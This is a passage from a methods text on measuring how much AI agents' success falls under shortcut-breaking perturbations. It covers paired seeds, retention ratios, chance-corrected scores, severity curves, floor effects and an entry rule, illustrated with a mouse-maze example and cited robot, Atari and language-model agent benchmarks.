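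Pairing probably won't cancel seed difficulty completely in a shortcut test, because the perturbation may hurt performance much more on some seeds than on others. Moving the dish one square changes little, while moving it across the maze can send the mouse the wrong way. If the true fall in performance varies between seeds with variance τ², the variance of the average fall is (τ² + 2B/J)/K, where K is the number of seeds, J is the number of runs per condition on each seed, and B is the variance between runs on the same seed and condition. If τ² is 0.05 and B is 0.15, the standard error with 100 seeds is 5.9 points for one run per condition, 3.9 for three and 2.8 for ten, and more runs on those seeds can't reduce it below 2.2. Running 300 seeds once per condition takes as many episodes as running 100 seeds three times, but gives a standard error of 3.4 instead of 3.9.

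Repeating a seed makes more sense when a new one takes a lot of work to set up, for example when someone has to rebuild a shelf for a physical robot. Extra repeats soon stop helping, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), uncertainty about language-model agents' success rates levelled off after about five attempts per task, and going up to ten added little.

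A pilot with 20 or 30 seeds gives a rough estimate of how often outcomes change. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used a larger pilot of 100 seeds, applied paired tests to growing subsets, and found that 50 seeds were enough to detect the typical improvements during training. It then used those 50 seeds to choose the best version of each agent.

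The final test should use new seeds, because the chosen version may have been partly lucky on the old ones. In one case, Ding and Do's chosen model solved 51.0% of the problems they had used to select it and 44.3% of fresh ones. In a perturbation test, such luck could raise the nominal score more than the perturbed score and exaggerate the drop between them. The tester should also decide the number of seeds before starting, since stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 makes false alarms much more common.

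## Measuring the fall in success

Suppose again that the mouse reaches the cheese on 80 of 100 seeds in ordinary mazes and on 65 of the same 100 when the dish moves. A tester could report this as a fall of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 19%, or the loss of a quarter of the seeds the mouse had solved, since it now fails on 20 of those and solves 5 it had failed. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the choice between them can change which of two agents looks more robust.

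### Six measures of one result

The table uses the example with two added assumptions: a random policy reaches the cheese on 10% of seeds in both conditions, and the mouse reaches it on 76% of seeds under a control perturbation that recolours a patch of wall. N, P and C are the success rates in the nominal, shortcut-breaking and control conditions, and R is the random policy's success rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Mouse | Question |
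|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in percentage points | N − P | 15 points | How many more failures are there per 100 episodes? |
| Retention ratio | P / N | 81% | How large is the new success rate compared with the old one? |
| Relative drop | 1 − P / N | 19% | What share of the old success rate is gone? |
| Chance-corrected change | (P − R) / (N − R) − 1, with R measured in each condition | −21% | How much of the agent's advantage over random behaviour is gone? |
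| Retention among seeds solved nominally | Seeds solved in both / seeds solved nominally | 60/80 = 75% | How many of the individual successes survive? |
| Drop in excess of the control's | (N − P) − (N − C) | 11 points | How much of the fall goes beyond what a similar-looking change causes? |

Papers use different names for these measures. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) calls the relative drop the "performance drop rate", and *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on noisy images, calls the retention ratio "relative robustness".

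The drop in percentage points matters most to someone who will use the agent, because it gives the number of extra failures per 100 attempts. The retention ratio is better for comparing agents with different nominal success rates. A fall from 90% to 75% and a fall from 30% to 15% are both 15 points, but the weaker agent has lost half its successes.

*Robust Onion* describes the ratio as independent of absolute performance, but its more accurate detectors also tended to retain a larger share of their accuracy. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, found something closer to the opposite in software that estimates quantities such as heart rate from other sensor readings. The most accurate of their six standard models had the largest relative increase in error when a sensor failed, while one of the least accurate degraded only mildly. Dividing by the nominal score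 puts agents on a common scale, but it does not make weak and strong agents comparable in every other way.

A retention ratio also needs a confidence interval. With paired seeds, the standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately

√((seeds lost + seeds gained) / (nominal successes × perturbed successes))

The mouse loses 20 seeds and gains 5, so the standard error of the log retention ratio is √(25 / (80 × 65)) = 0.069. The 95% interval for the retention ratio runs from about 71% to 93%.

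The most useful measure for a shortcut test is how much further success falls under the test perturbation than under the control. The nominal rate cancels, leaving C − P, so the tester can compare the two perturbed conditions directly. Suppose the mouse solves 16 seeds with the recoloured wall that it fails with the moved dish, and the reverse happens on 5 seeds. The difference is 11 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 20, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03.

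### Why selecting nominal successes exaggerates the fall

Retention among solved seeds is appealing because it excludes seeds the agent could not solve anyway. *XYEval* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to misleading advice, includes a similar measure. It keeps only the tasks a model solved without the advice, so the control score is 100% by construction, and measures the share of these that the model fails with the advice.

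This works well if the agent always gets the same result on the same task. If results vary between runs, the agent would also lose some of its nominal successes in a plain re-run.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a given seed, and suppose the perturbation has no effect at all. The expected retention among solved seeds is then

average of p² / average of p

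If the change is harmless and the agent has a 90% chance of success on half the seeds and a 50% chance on the rest, its success rate is 70% in both conditions. But it solves only 53% of seeds in both conditions on average, so its retention among the seeds it originally solved is 0.53 / 0.70 = 76%, and the change appears to eliminate about a quarter of its successes.

Real agents show the same effect. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four runs per task in each. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, so its overall success rate barely changed. It solved 10 tasks in every run, 83 in none and 35 in only some. Those 35 tasks accounted for 120 of its 200 successes. The paper's estimate of the variation within tasks implies that if a tester kept only the tasks the agent solved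 in one run and repeated them without changing anything, the agent would fail about 27% of them.

Small tests are especially likely to show a drop in success by chance. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm, and tested perturbations on eight layouts of a pick-up task. Without a perturbation, the model succeeded on all eight, so, as the paper notes, a perturbation could only lower the count. Under the standard protocol for the same task, it succeeded on 42 of 50. If the eight layouts were no easier than the others, a repeat without a perturbation would succeed on all eight only 25% of the time, so losing one or two episodes would be very weak evidence that a perturbation had an effect.

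Comparing total successes can hide losses, because new successes offset them. *ChromaFlow* (2026) compared two configurations of a tool-using agent on 53 tasks. The first solved 29 tasks and the second solved 27, a ratio of 93%. However, the second kept 23 of the first one's 29 successes, or 79%, and solved four tasks that the first had failed.

The tester can correct for the selection effect with a second nominal run. The first run selects the seeds, and the tester compares the second nominal run with the perturbed run on those seeds. If the agent repeats 76% of its successes without a perturbation and 60% with one, the perturbation accounts for about 16 percentage points of the fall. Sheng and colleagues used the same method to correct the rate at which their system rescued failed episodes.

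Even then, the result applies only to the selected seeds. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares configurations of language-model agents on tasks that every configuration can solve, but warns that these tasks may be few or unusually easy. It recommends reporting success on the full set of tasks as well.

### Seven robot policies under 22 perturbations

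*LIBERO-MOR* is large enough to show how the measures behave on real data. It tests seven robot policies on 40 LIBERO tasks, using 22 perturbations, each at three severities. The perturbations change the camera images, the instruction, the robot's movements, its surroundings or its readings of its own position. With five seeds per task, each policy has 200 nominal and 13,200 perturbed episodes, for a total of 93,800 across the seven policies.

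| Policy | Nominal success | Perturbed success | Drop (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 34.3 | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 36.0 | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 37.6 | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% |

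UniVLA's success rate falls by fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT's, 39.3 against 43.9, but UniVLA retains a smaller share of its original success, 50.2% against 52.6%. The two measures rank the models differently because UniVLA had a lower success rate before the perturbation. For someone choosing a robot, the perturbed success rates matter more than either measure, and OpenVLA-OFT's is 9 points higher.

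The disagreement follows from the arithmetic, but the data don't firmly establish which of the two policies is more robust. All of a policy's retention ratios divide by its success rate on the same 200 nominal episodes, so running more perturbed episodes can't remove an error in that rate. If the nominal episodes are independent, sampling error in the nominal rates alone gives the 2.4-point gap in retention a standard error of about 2 points, although pairing may cancel part of it.

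The contrast between CogACT and AVA-VLA is clearer. AVA-VLA's nominal success rate is one point higher, or two episodes in 200, but under perturbation CogACT succeeds 58.3% of the time and AVA-VLA 49.7%. Nominal success alone would not have revealed this difference. Because the nominal rates are nearly equal, the drop in points and the retention ratio rank the two models the same way.

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a measure by combining the absolute and relative falls. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, score models that answer questions about damaged charts. With success rates written as fractions, their score at one severity is

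1 − (1 − P) / ((P/N)² + 1/N)

The paper describes a scale from 0, for complete failure under perturbation, to 1, for no loss. That is true only for a model with a perfect nominal score. A model that falls from 0.4 to 0 gets 0.60, while one that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets 0.50, so the model that fails completely scores higher. The two numbers are easier to interpret separately than combined.

### General robustness and shortcuts

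Most of the LIBERO-MOR perturbations test general robustness. Blurring the camera or delaying the robot's commands makes the task harder but doesn't separate a suspected cue from the goal. A retention ratio of 50% under these perturbations is therefore evidence that a policy is fragile, but not that it relied on a shortcut.

A few of the perturbations could reveal shortcuts. Moving the camera could expose a policy that identifies the task from the viewpoint, and rewording the instruction could expose one that depends on exact phrases. But moving the camera also makes it harder to judge where objects are, so success could fall for that reason instead. Moving the dish puts a particular cue in conflict with the goal, which none of the 22 perturbations does.

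The results also show why a control is necessary. Saving the camera images as JPEG files at quality 90, a change people hardly notice, lowered the success rates of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT by 22.5 points each and that of AVA-VLA by 34. Many other mild perturbations caused similar drops. The policies may be extremely sensitive to tiny changes, or the perturbed runs may have differed unintentionally from the nominal ones in some other way. The cause cannot affect every perturbed run equally, because π0.5 still succeeded 93% of the time with five extra objects on the table. An empty perturbation would help distinguish these explanations.

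Mild compression can serve as a rough control in the meantime. When the instruction was mildly reworded, π0.5 succeeded 71% of the time, 26 points below its nominal rate but only 3.5 points below its rate with mild compression. That 3.5-point difference is within sampling error for 200 episodes per condition, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 26-point drop to the new wording.

### A collapse hidden in an average

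OpenVLA-OFT's overall retention was 52.6%, which greatly overstates how well it handled one perturbation. When the instruction contained extra, distracting clauses, it succeeded in only 2 of 600 episodes, even though the original instruction was still there.

OpenVLA-OFT's retention under the other three language perturbations (rewording, typing errors and vaguer instructions) was between 64% and 67%. The average across all four is 49%, which doesn't describe its response to any of them. The collapse under distracting clauses barely affects the overall average. Because these clauses are one of 22 perturbations, leaving them out would raise the model's perturbed success rate only from 48.6% to 50.9%.

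AVA-VLA collapsed in the same way, while the other five policies retained roughly 60–73% under the mildest version. The extra clauses clearly affected what OpenVLA-OFT did, which is further evidence that it doesn't ignore language completely. But we can't tell from this result which cue the policy was using. It may have followed the extra clauses, or the longer text may have been unlike anything in its training. To find out, a tester would have to look at what the robot did and add harmless text of the same length as a control.

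### Reading a severity curve

A severity curve plots success against the strength of a perturbation. These examples from LIBERO-MOR have very different shapes.

| Policy and perturbation | Nominal | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 92.5% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 2.0% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| UniVLA, motion blur | 79.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
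| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting clauses | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, extra objects | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT gets steadily worse as blur increases, so the strength of the blur matters. TBD-VLA loses 30 points at the mildest level and no more at stronger levels, which suggests that the amount of blur did not cause the loss. UniVLA has already collapsed at the mildest level, so finding where its decline begins would require testing even milder blur.

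Each point covers 200 episodes, so its standard error is about 3.4 points when success is near 65%. The small rises and falls in TBD-VLA's curve are therefore probably noise. The rise for π0.5 from 75.5% to 93% as more objects appear is far too large to be noise. GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA also did better with five extra objects than with one. The reason is unknown, but a tester can't assume that greater severity always makes a task harder.

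The levels may also differ in kind. In one LIBERO-MOR perturbation, the robot loses readings of its own position. At the mild level, 10% of readings are missing and the software substitutes the previous value. At the medium level, 50% are missing and it substitutes zeros. TBD-VLA's success fell from 68% to 39.5% between these levels, but we can't tell from the curve whether the extra missing readings or the zeros caused the drop.

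Levels with the same name are not comparable across perturbations either. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found that the same numbered level can cause very different losses depending on how the image is degraded. Moured and colleagues dealt with this by testing 42 people on charts at ten levels of damage. Their "easy" level is the highest level of damage at which at least 90% of participants could still answer correctly, and their "hard" level is the highest at which any participant could.

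Summarising a curve in one number requires another choice. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, joins the points with straight lines, finds the area underneath, and divides by the nominal score and the width of the severity range. For OpenVLA-OFT with motion blur at levels 1, 2 and 3, this gives

(41.25 + 14.25) / (2 × 92.5) = 0.30

where 41.25 and 14.25 are the average success rates between neighbouring levels. The blur at those levels is actually 5, 9 and 15 pixels wide. Using these widths instead gives 0.27, because the wider interval at the strong end counts for more.

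A summary can also measure the changes between neighbouring points on the curve instead of the curve's height. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images at different resolutions. Qwen2-VL-2B ranked as more robust than Qwen3-VL-8B by the size of the changes between neighbouring resolutions, but as less robust by how many initially correct answers stayed correct overall.

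Brandt and colleagues also measure the worst case, as the mildest severity at which a model does no better than a simple guess. For an agent, the comparison would be with a random policy instead. This measure would detect a collapse like the one caused by the distracting clauses, which an average over many perturbations hides.

The most informative scale in a shortcut test is the distance between the cue and the goal. The tester could place the dish two, five and ten squares from the cheese. A mouse that follows the dish will sometimes stumble on the cheese when the two are close, and should succeed less often as they move apart. If the mouse is only disrupted by seeing the dish in an unusual place, it should do about equally badly at every distance.

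### Scores that can be negative

Game scores, unlike success rates, can be negative. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21, so scores run from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues report that an agent trained with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 19 in the normal game and −15 against HackAtari's "lazy" opponent.

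The ordinary retention ratio would be −15/19, or −79%, and the relative drop would be 179%. Both figures imply that the agent lost more than all of its performance, which is impossible. They go wrong because a score of zero in Pong means a tie rather than no skill.

HackAtari's formula measures each score from the level of a random policy instead:

change = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

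M is the agent's score, R is the random policy's score, and the labels refer to the modified and original games. The random policy scored −20.62 in both versions of Pong. The DQN agent was therefore 19 + 20.62 = 39.62 points better than random in the original and −15 + 20.62 = 5.62 points better in the modified game, so

change = (5.62 − 39.62) / 39.62 = −0.86

The agent lost 86% of its advantage over random play. The paper's 95% interval for the modified score, −17 to −12, corresponds to losses of 91% to 78%.

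The correction can reverse a comparison. An agent trained with C51, a later relative of DQN, fell from 5 to −13. Its uncorrected relative drop is 360%, twice that of DQN, but its chance-corrected loss is only 70%. Human players in the same study improved from −15.19 to −12.2. Dividing the second score by the first gives 0.80, which would look like a 20% loss, while the corrected formula gives a 55% gain. The human scores varied widely, so the true gain could be much smaller or absent.

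The calculated loss also depends on accurate random scores. For Bowling, the study lists a random score of 63.12 in the original game. This figure may be an error, since earlier work gives 23.1 and the study itself lists 24.25 for a variant that only shifts the player. With 63.12, the formula gives the DQN agent a 70% loss on a variant that moves the pins to the top of the lane. With 23.1, the loss is 555%, because the agent scored only slightly above random in the original game, which makes the denominator small.

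### Averaging over tasks and games

There are two ways to average retention over several tasks. Suppose an agent's success falls from 90% to 45% on one task and stays at 10% on another. The ratio of means divides the total success rate afterwards (45% + 10%) by the total before (90% + 10%), which gives 55%. The mean of ratios averages the retention on each task, 50% and 100%, which gives 75%.

The ratio of means estimates what share of the agent's successes remains, so tasks with high nominal success count for more. The mean of ratios weights every task equally, even one the agent rarely completed under nominal conditions. For success rates, the ratio of means is usually the safer choice. The two can be close. For the seven LIBERO-MOR policies, both are 58% because most of the nominal rates are similar.

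Atari scores need a different approach because each game has its own units. StarGunner scores run to tens of thousands, so Pong scores would barely affect a total of the two. Testers therefore calculate the percentage change for each game and then average, but a single game can still dominate the average. On a variant of Asterix, the C51 agent's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812 while the random score rose from 219 to 2,063, so the agent's advantage over random play grew by 957%. If the agent had lost 90% of its advantage on each of nine other games, the mean change over all ten would still be a gain of 15%.

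Delfosse and colleagues aggregate results with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters before averaging. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), a study of how perturbations change robots' movements, reports the median change across tasks for each perturbation. Both methods keep one extreme result from dominating, but they can also discard a total collapse, which a shortcut test is meant to find.

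Brandt and colleagues use the geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. This suits their error ratios, but a retention ratio can be zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 never succeeded under strong defocus blur, so its geometric mean over all conditions would be zero, even though it had the best overall retention of the seven policies.

An overall score depends on which perturbations the designers included as well as on the formula. In LIBERO-MOR, ten of the 22 perturbations affect the camera images and only two affect the surroundings, so vision makes up 45% of the overall score. UniVLA is especially weak on the vision perturbations. If the five groups of perturbations counted equally, UniVLA would retain 56.0% of its success and OpenVLA-OFT 54.3%, which would put UniVLA ahead instead of behind.

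### What to report

LIBERO-MOR recommends giving the nominal and perturbed success rates first, then the retention ratio, then results by perturbation and severity. A shortcut test also needs controls and paired outcomes, so a reasonable minimum is:

- the number of seeds, and the success rate in the nominal, control and shortcut-breaking conditions;
- the number of seeds lost and gained, with the same numbers for a plain re-run if the agent's results vary;
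- the drop in points and the drop in excess of the control's, each with a confidence interval;
- the retention ratio;
- a random policy's score in each condition, and the chance-corrected change if random behaviour often succeeds or scores can be negative;
- separate results for each perturbation and severity, before any average.

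## When nominal success is too low to interpret

A policy that picks its moves at random has no skill to lose when the dish moves, so it reaches the cheese about as often as before. If it succeeds in 10% of mazes in both conditions, its retention ratio is 100%, which makes it look perfectly robust. The seven robot policies in *LIBERO-MOR* have ratios of 50–65%.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, noticed this problem with image classifiers. They divide a network's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on clean ones, so an untrained network with random outputs would score 1, the same as a network that distortion doesn't affect. They therefore compare two networks only when their clean accuracies are similar. Two language models in *AgentPerturb* can be compared this way because both scored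 64.0 on one set of unperturbed tasks. One lost almost three times as much as the other under perturbation, and a difference in starting level can't explain that. Matching starting levels doesn't help when testing a single weak agent, and two equally weak agents can both look robust.

When nominal success is very low, it has little room to fall, which is called the floor effect. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robot policies on 8,000 pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, something changed partway through, such as the target's position or the camera angle. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed episodes. It kept 57% of its success rate, while MolmoAct2, which dropped 13.4 points from 80.3%, kept 83%.

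The same thing can happen within one policy. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions the X-VLA policy took before receiving a new camera image. It succeeded in 10.8% of the disturbed episodes with two actions per image and in 39.2% with sixteen. Yet the gap in success between disturbed and undisturbed episodes was larger with sixteen, so someone who looked only at the gap would choose two, the setting where the robot nearly always fails.

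Some measures have the opposite bias and make a weak model look fragile. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* counts a language model as robust on a question only if it gives equivalent answers under all 24 test configurations, such as rewordings. A model that guesses at random between two answers would do so on about one in eight million questions.

### Headroom above a naive reference

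Brandt and colleagues, who studied software that estimates quantities from sensor readings, compare each model with a naive predictor that always outputs the training average. The naive predictor's error divided by the model's error on clean data gives the model's headroom, H. A model with H = 1 is no better than naive. If faulty sensors multiply the model's error by r, the share of its advantage that it loses is

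(r − 1) / (H − 1)

The table applies this to their results for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

| Quantity estimated | Headroom H | Average rise in error with a faulty sensor | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 9.5 | 116% | 14% |
| Air pollution (PM10) | 1.49 | 6% | 12% |
| Chemical concentration in a plant | 1.31 | 0.7% | 2% |

XGBoost loses about the same share of its advantage on air pollution as on battery charge, although its error rises far less on air pollution. The chemical plant data still look easy after this correction, perhaps because each test corrupts one of 33 sensors, compared with one of seven for the battery.

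Errors can also rise above the naive level, as when one model's average error on tyre temperature ended up 38% higher. Agents have a stricter limit because their success rate can't fall below zero.

### A ratio of 0.5 from 90 successes or from 10

Suppose one agent falls from 90 successes in 100 episodes to 45 in another 100, and a second falls from 10 to 5. Both have a retention ratio of 0.5. If the samples are independent, with a nominal successes, b perturbed successes and n episodes in each condition, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

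√(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

The logarithm is useful because a ratio can't go below 0 but has no upper limit, which makes its errors lopsided. To get a 95% interval, the tester multiplies and divides the ratio by e raised to 1.96 times the standard error of the ratio's logarithm.

| Nominal | Perturbed | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 | √(1/90 + 1/45 − 0.02) = 0.115 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
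| 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | √(1/10 + 1/5 − 0.02) = 0.529 | 0.18 to 1.41 |

The first agent clearly lost a large part of its success, but the second may have lost four fifths of its own success or gained two fifths. Measuring the second agent's change as precisely as the first's would take 2,100 episodes per condition.

Paired seeds help, but not enough to establish a fall. Even in the best case, where the second agent's five perturbed successes are all on seeds it also solved nominally, there are only five discordant pairs, too few for McNemar's exact test to reach significance. The paired formula from the previous section gives an interval of 0.27 to 0.93, which seems to show a fall, but the formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few successes, so the exact test is more reliable here.

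The ratio is undefined when there are no nominal successes. Statisticians sometimes add half a success to each count to avoid dividing by zero. But if an agent fails all 100 episodes in both conditions, the corrected ratio is 1 with an interval from 0.02 to 50, which is uninformative. The tester can conclude only that the nominal success rate is probably below 3%. Zero successes in the perturbed condition are much less of a problem. A fall from 90 successes to 0 is unmistakable, even though the log formula can't provide an interval for it.

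### Ceilings, and floors in the perturbed condition

The opposite problem is a ceiling, where the task is so easy that success stays high whatever the agent relies on. In a very small maze, a mouse that heads for the dish may bump into the cheese before time runs out, so success near 100% in both conditions would be weak evidence that it looks for cheese. Using a larger maze or a shorter time limit, or counting steps, would give better evidence.

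High nominal success does not create a ceiling problem if the perturbed version is hard enough to separate agents. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), language-model agents that call software tools succeeded 97.9% of the time without perturbation, and 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% of the time under light, medium and heavy perturbation. Renaming the tools left success at 93.0%, while removing evidence from the tools' replies cut it to 14.2%. A tester would want to confirm that the tasks were still solvable without that evidence before blaming the agents for the 14.2%.

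A perturbation can also be severe enough to hide differences. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), one change to how the robot executes its movements cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.0% and π0's to 5.0%. If a control perturbation lowered success this much, a shortcut-breaking one could hardly lower it further, and the difference between the two drops would be close to zero even for an agent that relied entirely on the shortcut.

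Making the perturbation milder can fix this. X-VLA succeeded 68.2% of the time with the camera left alone. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera before an episode started, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, and when they moved it partway through, it succeeded 12.4% of the time. With a quarter of that change, the success rates were 36.0% and 51.7%, so the difference between them grew from 11 points to nearly 16.

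### The floor in CoinRun is above 50%

Accidental successes can put the floor well above zero. In CoinRun, a script by Armstrong and colleagues that switches at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected the moved coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent collected it in 59.13%.

The trained agent collected 59% of the coins, which is 8 on a scale where the script scores 0 and collecting every coin scores 100. Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins. It received no reward there, but it inferred two possible goals from images, and a person chose the right one. It collected 71.70% of the coins, which is 36 on the same scale. The raw percentages greatly understate the difference between the two agents.

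Whether a score suggests coin-seeking depends heavily on the baseline. A policy that chose equally among all of CoinRun's moves would often walk backwards and probably wouldn't get far. Against that baseline, 59.13% would look like good evidence of coin-seeking. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the one in Langosco and colleagues' original experiment, and that one of the original authors confirmed they had used a different baseline (the estimate for a policy that can't see the coin).

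Accidental success may also differ between conditions. In ordinary levels, the script has to survive to the end to reach the coin, but a moved coin may be only a few steps from the start. Suppose the script succeeds in 30% of ordinary levels and 55% of levels with moved coins, and an agent succeeds in 60% of both. The agent's retention ratio is 100%, but its lead over the script falls from 30 percentage points to 5.

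### An entry rule

Before running the agent in the perturbed environment, the tester should check that a fall could show up. This takes three success rates: the agent's in nominal conditions (N), a random policy's in nominal conditions (R), and that of a simple script which follows the suspected cue in the perturbed environment (F). An agent that relied completely on the cue would fall to about F, so N − F is the room available. The test goes ahead only if

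- the lower end of the 95% interval for N is above R;
- N − F is larger than the smallest fall that matters;
- the planned number of seeds is enough to detect that fall.

An agent that reaches the cheese in 14 of 100 mazes does not qualify if a random policy reaches it in 10%, because the interval for the agent's success rate, about 9% to 22%, includes the random rate. An agent with a higher success rate can still fail the second condition. If it collects the coin in 60% of ordinary CoinRun levels and the rightward script collects 55.5% of moved coins, complete reliance on "go right" would lower its success rate by only 4.5 points when the coin is moved.

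The third condition requires the most seeds. The table assumes that F is 5%, that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an agent that loses half of its room, and that pairing brings no benefit. The first row is only a rough guide because the formula is inaccurate for so few seeds.

| Nominal success | Perturbed success after losing half the room | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.5% | 15 |
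| 50% | 27.5% | 70 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 380 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |

No single cut-off works for every test. SmolVLA's 26.1% success rate came from 8,000 undisturbed episodes, or about 2,090 successes, which is plenty to interpret. On the 240 cases with unusual object positions, the same policy succeeded only once, which is too few to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that near-zero drops in success clustered in categories where undisturbed success was below 20%, and they advise against claiming that a policy is robust on tasks it can't already do.

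The tester should set the rule for excluding weak agents before running the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep a weak agent if its success rate falls a lot and exclude it if it doesn't.

### Raising nominal success

When an agent does not qualify, the simplest remedy is to use easier levels. The tester should choose them by a property such as maze size, because keeping only the levels the agent happened to solve would bring back the selection effect from the previous section. Easier levels can also raise accidental success, so the tester needs to measure F again.

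*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the environment affects task scores. Language-model agents play a grid-world game modelled on *Among Us*, either as crewmates, who walk to tasks and complete them, or as impostors, who try to stop them. The average task score fell from 0.46 on maps with four rooms to 0.30 on maps with sixteen.

Longer training may also help, but it produces a different policy, and the verdict then applies only to the new policy. It also doesn't always work. Shindo and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on small maps with no other players, and 2,500 updates barely improved it. They used only 16 samples per update and describe the run as a feasibility check, so it is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

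A partial-progress score can make a test informative when the agent gets close but fails at the last step. *SocialGrid* counts the tasks an agent reached and faced as well as those it completed. Completing a task can take up to 13 repeated actions. For robots, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper came within 18 cm of the object it was approaching. They took the cases a policy solved both with the original camera and when the camera moved partway through, and looked at the episodes that failed when the camera had moved before the start. X-VLA never got that close in 74 of 106 such episodes, compared with 2 of 59 for another policy, HiMem-WAM. A robot that rarely grasps anything may still reach consistently for one object, and the tester can count which object it reaches for.

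The partial score should not give credit for following the shortcut. Distance travelled to the right would be a bad progress score for CoinRun, because an agent that ignores the coin would do very well on it.

Sometimes an agent scores low because it lacks a skill the test isn't meant to measure. *SocialGrid* was built to test whether agents can identify impostors, but many of them could hardly get around the map. Shindo and colleagues therefore added an optional aid that uses a standard route-finding algorithm to compute the way to each task and includes the best next action in the agent's prompt. They tested eight models for 20 episodes each, with seven crewmates and no impostors. With the aid, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, went from completing about half its tasks to all of them. The other models improved substantially but did not reach 100%.

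With the aid on, the agents still identified impostors poorly. Averaged over all pairings of models, 29.9% of crewmates' votes were against an impostor. A random vote would be right 33% of the time at the start, when two of the other six players are impostors. Bad navigation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they did poorly. The comparison with chance is less certain, because the paper's analysis of 64,184 votes gives the overall accuracy as 40.2% in one place and 43.1% in another. Chance accuracy also rises to 40% after one crewmate is eliminated and 50% after two, so a proper baseline would have to be calculated vote by vote.

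An aid like this can invalidate a shortcut test if it settles the choice being tested. A mouse given directions to the cheese will reach the cheese even if it would otherwise have gone to the dish. The aid should instead provide routes to both the cheese and the dish, so that the agent still has to choose between them. Even then, the result applies only to the agent with the aid, because the agent may behave differently without it.

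### When to report "not testable"

If the remedies fail, or would change the task too much, the tester should report "not testable". By contrast, suppose the smallest drop in success that matters is 15 percentage points, and an agent reaches the cheese in 88 of 100 ordinary mazes and in 86 of 100 other mazes where the dish has moved. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 11, so the tester can say that the test found no shortcut large enough to matter.

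A second agent succeeds in 8 mazes and then in 7. Its interval is narrower, running from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 8. This also excludes a 15-point fall, but an agent that succeeds 8% of the time can't fall by 15 points, whatever it relies on. Its result would look much the same whether it followed the dish, looked for the cheese or wandered about.

"Not testable" applies to a particular combination of agent, task and measure, so the report should give N, R and F, the number of seeds and the remedies tried. The same agent may still be testable with another measure. In *SocialGrid*, 62.8% of crewmates' votes came with weak reasons such as another player's erratic movement. Detection accuracy is too close to chance for a drop in it to show whether erratic movement drives the votes, but a tester could make an innocent player move erratically and count the votes against that player.

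The wording matters most for an agent that is still in training. Yang and colleagues studied a tool-using agent and concluded that a shortcut forms only around a tool the agent has learned to use well. If this is true of other agents, an early version may have no measurable shortcut because it can't yet do the task. A developer who records "no shortcut found" at that stage might then skip the test on a later version, which may have learned the task and the shortcut together.

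## Classifying failed episodes

When the tester moved the dish, the mouse failed on 35 of 100 seeds. If it spent those episodes sitting beside the dish, it probably looks for dishes. If it kept bumping into walls, the change may have confused it, and it may not be looking for the dish. The success rate is 65% in both cases, so the tester has to label each failed episode by what the mouse did. The labels help separate goal failures, in which the agent competently pursues the wrong target, from capability failures.

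Seven labels cover most of what agents do when they fail.

| Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Decoy capture | Goes to the decoy and stays or stops there |
| Return to old location | Goes to where the goal was in training and stays or stops there |
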